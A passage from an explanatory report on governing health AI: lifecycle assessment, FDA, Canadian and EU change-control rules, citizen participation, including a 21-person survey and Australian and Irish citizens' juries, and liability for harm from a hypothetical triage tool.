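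An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the problem. If the developer sets aside some of the same records for testing, the test answers contain the same inflated codes, and the algorithm scores well by repeating them. A regulator might also find nothing unsafe about the procedure. An HTA body has more reason to notice because it considers costs and local practice, but it would need clinical notes that show what the doctors really did. The review also mentions the danger that an insurer might pay only for what the algorithm recommends. Doctors at the second hospital would then have to follow the first hospital's billing habits to get paid.

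### Lifecycle assessment and its price

The outdated tool fails after approval, and the inflated one may gain approval because its fault lies outside what the regulator normally examines. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues call for a "lifecycle" approach, in which evaluation continues as long as a technology is in use, and for more cooperation between regulators and HTA bodies. They also hint at a wider reform of how governments oversee health technology.

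Bélisle-Pipon and his co-authors acknowledge that continuous reassessment takes a great deal of money and staff, that most of the burden falls on public evaluators, and that health technology assessment (HTA) agencies were not equipped for it. They reply that AI already creates extra work for these agencies, which would have to deal with tools that behave unexpectedly even without continuous reassessment. This is fair, but it doesn't settle who should pay. An agency with a fixed budget that rechecks old tools every year will assess fewer new ones, and patients may wait longer for something useful. The review also leaves open whether regulators or HTA bodies are better placed to handle the ethical and social questions. The authors explain that the literature rarely distinguishes between the two, so it offers little guidance on how to divide the work.

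HTA was still adapting to AI some years later. In *Health technology assessment framework for artificial intelligence-based technologies*, Di Bidino, Daugbjerg and colleagues (2024) asked 46 experts, nearly all of them in Europe, to rate 65 topics that an assessment of AI might cover. The experts rated the topics twice, and saw the group's first ratings before the second round. At least 70% of them rated each of 48 topics as critical. These included 14 of the 20 topics that the standard European model lacked, such as the accuracy of the AI model and bias in its data. The study started from the assumption that AI needs a dedicated framework, so it isn't independent evidence that one is needed.

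The same experts ranked organisational matters lowest. If Bélisle-Pipon is right that much of the danger lies in the workplace where the software is used, assessors who followed the experts' priorities would focus on the wrong things. They would examine the triage tool's accuracy closely but might not check whether the clinician had time to disagree with it.

Including monitoring in a framework is also much easier than carrying it out. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) compared 19 frameworks for governing health AI. Sixteen include maintenance and monitoring, but 17 scored three or less out of seven for implementability, which covers factors such as the resources a framework needs and the obstacles to using it.

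### When nobody notices the tool

Monitoring may also weaken simply because people lose interest. In his June 2024 essay, Bélisle-Pipon describes how health AI has become routine. Systems that help radiologists find anomalies in scans once made headlines, but now they are often one more layer of software, "unnoticed unless absent". He grants that this may be a sign of success, and asks whether AI has become like electricity or the internet. But he worries about the "AI fatigue" that comes with routine use. People who have stopped noticing a system are less likely to ask whether it treats some patients worse than others or whether the hospital could still manage without it.

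The essay offers no evidence that oversight has weakened. It cites research suggesting that some patients are indifferent to whether AI played a part in their care and don't think anyone needs to tell them. This indifference is separate from how vigilant staff are, although it means fewer patients will ask questions.

Bélisle-Pipon gives bioethicists the task of resisting fatigue by keeping the debates alive and tied to practice. Bioethicists can raise questions about a triage tool, but they usually can't switch it off. His comparison with electricity suggests a more reliable remedy. Hardly anyone thinks about a hospital's wiring, but it is reasonably safe because inspectors check it on a schedule, whether or not anybody is worried. Retesting algorithms on fixed dates, and naming a person who must act on the results, would depend less on people staying interested.

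The essay is also in tension with the 2021 review, in which he and his co-authors expected the sense that AI is exceptional to fade as health systems got used to it. They treated habituation as the normal end of any lasting disruption, but by 2024 he saw habituation as a risk in itself. The two views are compatible if people can stop being amazed by AI and still check it, but he doesn't explain how an institution manages that.

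### Whether AI needs rules of its own

Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues found no author in their sample who clearly argued that AI needs nothing special because medicine has already absorbed many new technologies. They interpreted this cautiously, since scholars have little incentive to publish an article saying that nothing is new. Two of the sources they reviewed did note that AI shares many problems with existing technologies. People had discussed genetics in the same excited terms twenty years earlier, and nanotechnology in the 2010s. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues also asked whether health care, rather than AI, is the exception, since it may be the most heavily regulated sector that AI has entered.

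The American Journal of Bioethics has since published a commentary on the risk of treating health AI as too exceptional, called *The Perils of AI over-Exceptionalism in Healthcare* (2025). Others want more special treatment for AI. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should write specific rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), he thinks such models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

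The case for lifecycle assessment doesn't depend on whether AI is exceptional. Drug regulators already watch for side effects after approval, for reasons that don't require drugs to be exceptional. The care-home example assumes only that patients change while the tool stays the same. Similarly, the 2021 review says that HTA must adapt whether or not exceptionalism proves valid.

### The rules in 2026

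The United States has a partial answer to the problem of updates. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application each time. The triage developer could promise to retrain its tool every year on recent patients and state which tests each new version must pass. This makes updating easier, but it doesn't require developers to update their tools or help poor hospitals pay for updates.

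The FDA has moved more slowly on broader guidance. It has placed its final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifecycle on the B-list of a guidance agenda, below its first priorities. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance topics for fiscal year 2027.

The FDA is still consulting on how to regulate generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Its discussion paper of August 18 (FDA, 2026) sought views on how to assess risk, evaluate products before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access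 and discourage investment. More than 500 commenters gave the FDA conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Canada and the European Union have also accepted the idea of planned changes. Health Canada's 2025 guidance on machine learning-enabled medical devices lets a manufacturer submit a change plan with its licence application. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to monitor them after sale. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027 for such devices.

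Regulators have therefore gone some way towards the lifecycle approach that the 2021 review recommended, mostly by making it easier for companies to change their products. They have made less visible progress on cooperating with HTA bodies, which the review also called for. The United States has no national HTA body for the FDA to share the work with. Canada has both a regulator and an HTA body, but the review didn't specify which of them should check for effects such as the 60 extra patients in the waiting room.

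## The public's part in governing health AI

In the example of the outdated triage tool, 60 more people a year wait when they should be in treatment. None of them chose the tool, and few would know that the hospital uses one. Couture, Roy and colleagues (2023), including Bélisle-Pipon, argue in *Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Population Health and the Public's Role* that citizens should help govern health AI because it affects people who did not choose it. Some do not use it or have no access to it, while others, such as patients whose treatment depends on it, cannot refuse it. They take this argument from Bernd Stahl's work on AI ethics and add that involving citizens may make governance more transparent and promote trust.

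A regulator could consider these patients' interests without consulting them, so the argument for consulting them needs a further premise, either that officials tend to misjudge what people want or that people are entitled to speak for themselves. The triage tool's cut-off for "low risk" makes both plausible. Engineers can calculate how many emergencies each cut-off would miss, but they have no special authority to decide how many missed emergencies are acceptable in exchange for a shorter queue. Trust is a weaker reason to consult patients, because it benefits them only if the tool is trustworthy.

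### Who writes the guidelines

In a related study that Bélisle-Pipon designed, he and three co-authors examined 47 major documents from governments, companies, international bodies and civil society to see how organisations produce ethical guidelines for AI in general. Only 38% of the documents reported involving any stakeholders, and 9% (about four documents) reported involving citizens. About 15% explained how their authors arrived at their ethical advice. Companies were the least likely to involve anyone from outside.

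The co-authors also found that guidelines written with stakeholders were more comprehensive and easier to apply. Involvement may have improved them, but organisations with the time and money to consult people can also write more thorough guidance. The percentages cover only what the documents disclose, so some organisations may have consulted citizens without reporting it.

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor criticise AI ethics guidelines for being vague and for the lack of local stakeholders in writing them. They warn that such guidelines can become an "ethics buffer", which signals good intentions without guiding practice. For a hospital tool, however, the users who must work out the details that guidelines leave open are mostly staff. A panel of local residents could say what risk they would accept, but a triage nurse would be needed to point out that staff at the desk have no time to check the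 tool's score.

### A survey of 21 people

For the 2023 paper, Couture and colleagues surveyed 11 citizens and 10 experts online, in French, about AI in population health. This field deals with the health of whole groups, and its uses of AI include predicting outbreaks. The team emailed experts in AI, population health, ethics and health law. They found citizens through social media and academic mailing lists, then chose among them for variety in age, gender, ethnicity, background and knowledge of the topic. The questions covered the ethics of using AI in this field, the role of citizens in governing it, and whether a digital app could help citizens take part.

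Seventeen of the 21 respondents thought AI was good for population health. Twenty agreed that citizens must be involved in governing it, and the other was neutral. They agreed less when Couture and colleagues asked them to compare citizens' contribution with that of four other groups.

| Citizens compared with | More important | Equally important | Less important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians and public decision-makers | 5 (24%) | 15 (71%) | 1 (5%) |
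| AI developers | 5 (24%) | 10 (48%) | 6 (29%) |
| Ethicists and jurists | 1 (5%) | 12 (57%) | 8 (38%) |
| Population health specialists | 0 (0%) | 13 (62%) | 8 (38%) |

Most respondents rated citizens equal to ethicists and jurists, and to population health specialists. Almost everyone who saw a difference put citizens lower. Nearly half the panel were experts, and the published figures don't separate their answers from the citizens' answers, so some of these experts may have ranked their own profession first. Politicians did worst in the comparison, although they are the only group in the table that voters can remove.

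The near-consensus is weak evidence about the wider public. Only 21 people took part, and 17 of them had a university degree. The team did no statistical hypothesis testing and acknowledges that a panel like this was likely to favour public participation. Someone who thought citizens should leave AI to specialists would have had little reason to volunteer.

### Four levels of involvement

Respondents also described in their own words what citizens should do. Couture and colleagues sorted the answers into four levels, from least to most demanding. The triage examples below are this report's own illustrations.

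- **Information.** Citizens learn how AI is used and governed. The hospital could publish how many emergencies its triage tool misses.
- **Consultation.** Citizens give their views, for instance in focus groups or on ethics committees. Respondents suggested discussing acceptable error thresholds, which for the triage tool would mean the cut-off.
- **Decision-making.** Citizens share in decisions about policy, public investment and the use of their data. Residents could have votes on the board that decides whether to buy the tool.
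- **Design.** Citizens take part in research and development. Former patients could work with the developer on which outcome the tool should predict.

The team compare these levels with the International Association for Public Participation's spectrum, which ends with the public making the final decision. They recommend exploring how that could work for AI in population health but don't propose a method.

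Their ranking puts design last because it demands the most involvement, but design does not necessarily give citizens the most power. A former patient could spend months helping a developer design a product and have no say in whether the hospital buys it, while a resident on the purchasing board could help reject it in an evening. Power is a better guide to accountability than involvement, because it is fair to ask people to explain a decision only if they could have changed it.

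Respondents were lukewarm about the proposed app. On a scale where 0 was neutral and 1 meant "somewhat agree", they gave an average of 1.00 to the claim that it could inform the public, 0.81 to the claim that it could support collective decisions, and only 0.29 to the claim that it could rigorously measure citizens' attitudes. The statement that citizens must be involved had scored 2.05. Respondents feared that only people already interested in AI would use the app, and that its makers might find what they expected to find. Couture and colleagues, who plan to launch such an app in Canada, reply that nearly nine in ten Canadians have broadband and that digital tools can reach young people. But broadband access doesn't address the concern that people uninterested in AI wouldn't use the app.

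### Whether more participation is more democratic

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) of Syracuse University makes five objections to the call to involve more people in more decisions about AI. The call does not answer a demand for legitimacy, and it overlaps with existing governance structures. Participation takes resources in a way that leads to injustices, has moral blind spots of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt the call. He would instead improve the democratic quality of administration, which for the triage tool might mean a regulator that publishes its reasons and answers to parliament.

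Couture and colleagues present a milder version of his view, that involving as many citizens as possible is not enough and that citizens must have real influence on decisions. They reply that such reservations are much less likely to arise in health. People widely treat health as a fundamental value, and many movements already demand a voice in it under the slogan "nothing about us without us".

This reply shows why decisions about health matter, but it doesn't show that participation improves them. The overlap Himmelreich complains of may be greatest in health, which already has regulators, HTA agencies and ethics committees. Bélisle-Pipon and his co-authors suggested in their 2021 review that health care may be the most heavily regulated sector AI has entered. They could answer that existing bodies rarely hear from citizens, and the study of 47 guidelines gives this some support. Himmelreich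 could respond that citizens already elect the governments that oversee those bodies.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "democratize". In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) note that people still dispute its meaning, and they reject eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions. Himmelreich objects to broad and direct participation, so his arguments count much more against giving citizens votes or seats in design workshops than against publishing a tool's error rate.

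### Two citizens' juries

Citizens' juries provide some evidence on what serious participation requires and achieves. Organisers recruit a small group that roughly matches the population, let it question experts, and ask it for recommendations. In 2023, a jury in Australia considered when, if ever, the country's health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) report in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* that the jury welcomed clinical uses of AI, provided that strong governance was in place.

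*Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) later assessed how well the jury had worked. The organisers had started from 6,000 randomly selected households and chosen volunteers who matched the population by age, education and other characteristics, which avoided some of the bias in the 2023 survey. The 28 jurors who finished each spent at least 24 hours on the jury over three and a half weeks and received $1,015. The share who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%. This measures confidence more directly than knowledge, but the transcripts also show jurors using the evidence and weighing trade-offs.

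The jury met 67 of 77 quality criteria, according to a four-person evaluation team, three of whom had helped run the jury. It clearly failed three criteria, all about openness. The organisers did not publish the names of everyone who had influenced the design, tell jurors who had chosen the evidence, or publicly declare those people's conflicts of interest. Nearly a third of jurors wanted more time, and the organisers did not pay for childcare. This lends some support to Himmelreich's worry about resources, since people with small children would find it harder to take part for 24 hours.

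Frost and colleagues also regret that few policymakers took part, which limited the jury's chance of influencing policy. The University of Wollongong, the organisers' institution, says in *AI will transform Australian healthcare. What should we do to get ready?* that the jury's recommendations informed a national policy roadmap. An editorial in the Medical Journal of Australia, *Artificial intelligence in health care*, argues that the jury's value depends on carrying out the recommendations and continuing to involve the public.

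In Ireland, IPPOSI, a platform for patient organisations, science and industry, ran a 24-person citizens’ jury on AI in healthcare from September to December 2024. A recommendation passed if at least 80% of jurors could "live with it" or liked it better than that (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare*). The jury passed 25 recommendations, including a statutory regulator for health AI and a national strategy by 2026. Jurors also wanted strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). The law firm Beauchamps reports that Ireland has since published a health AI strategy for 2026 to 2030. The timing fits the jury's request but does not show that the jury caused it.

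### What participation can do after harm

Some respondents in the 2023 survey thought citizens could help make humans accountable for the consequences of using AI. Some worried that AI would misidentify diseases, but none raised liability for medical errors. Couture and colleagues remark on this because liability is an important topic in the literature, and their 2025 review groups it with responsibility and accountability as one theme. Respondents may not have raised liability because the questions were about societal issues and general policy, not about who should be liable for a mistake.

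The public may also give an answer that Bélisle-Pipon would resist. Couture and colleagues cite a study by Khullar and others in which the public tended to hold physicians responsible for AI errors, while health care specialists tended to hold vendors and organisations responsible. If a citizens' jury took the public's view, it would strengthen the rule that clinicians are responsible by default, a rule he doubts.

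Liability came up in a public consultation in Ireland. The Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA) gave patients, families, carers and staff six weeks to comment on its draft guidance on health AI (*Public consultation on draft National Guidance for the Responsible and Safe use*). According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026), the Medical Protection Society objected that the draft did not mention liability, and pointed out that AI providers sometimes use contracts to limit or exclude their responsibility. The Medical Protection Society supports 16,000 health professionals in Ireland, who would benefit if more liability fell on AI providers. HIQA has since published the guidance, along with a report on stakeholder involvement.

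Medical Brief reports I. Glenn Cohen's warning that harmed patients may struggle to learn how a product works, show that its design or use was at fault, and prove that it caused the harm. The parties may also blame one another. A citizens' jury can't investigate the death of the man in the triage case or order anyone to compensate his family, but it could recommend rules that would help future families, such as a duty to preserve the tool's records and hand them over, or a compensation fund that doesn't require proof of fault.

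The wording of such rules would matter. The Independent quotes Kim Lennard, one of the Irish jurors, who wanted a strong regulator "holding those who misuse it accountable". A regulator with only that power might be unable to help the family in the triage case, because a hospital can use a tool as its maker intended and still harm a patient.

Participation could even make it harder to find someone who will answer. If residents had helped set the cut-off, the hospital could tell the family that the public had accepted the risk. The family would then have a fifth party to question, one that could neither compensate them nor change the tool. If the residents had only advised the hospital, it would still have made the decision and should still have to defend it. If they had voted on the cut-off, they would also owe the family an explanation. They could explain why they thought the shorter queue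 was worth some missed emergencies, but not why the tool gave this man a low score.
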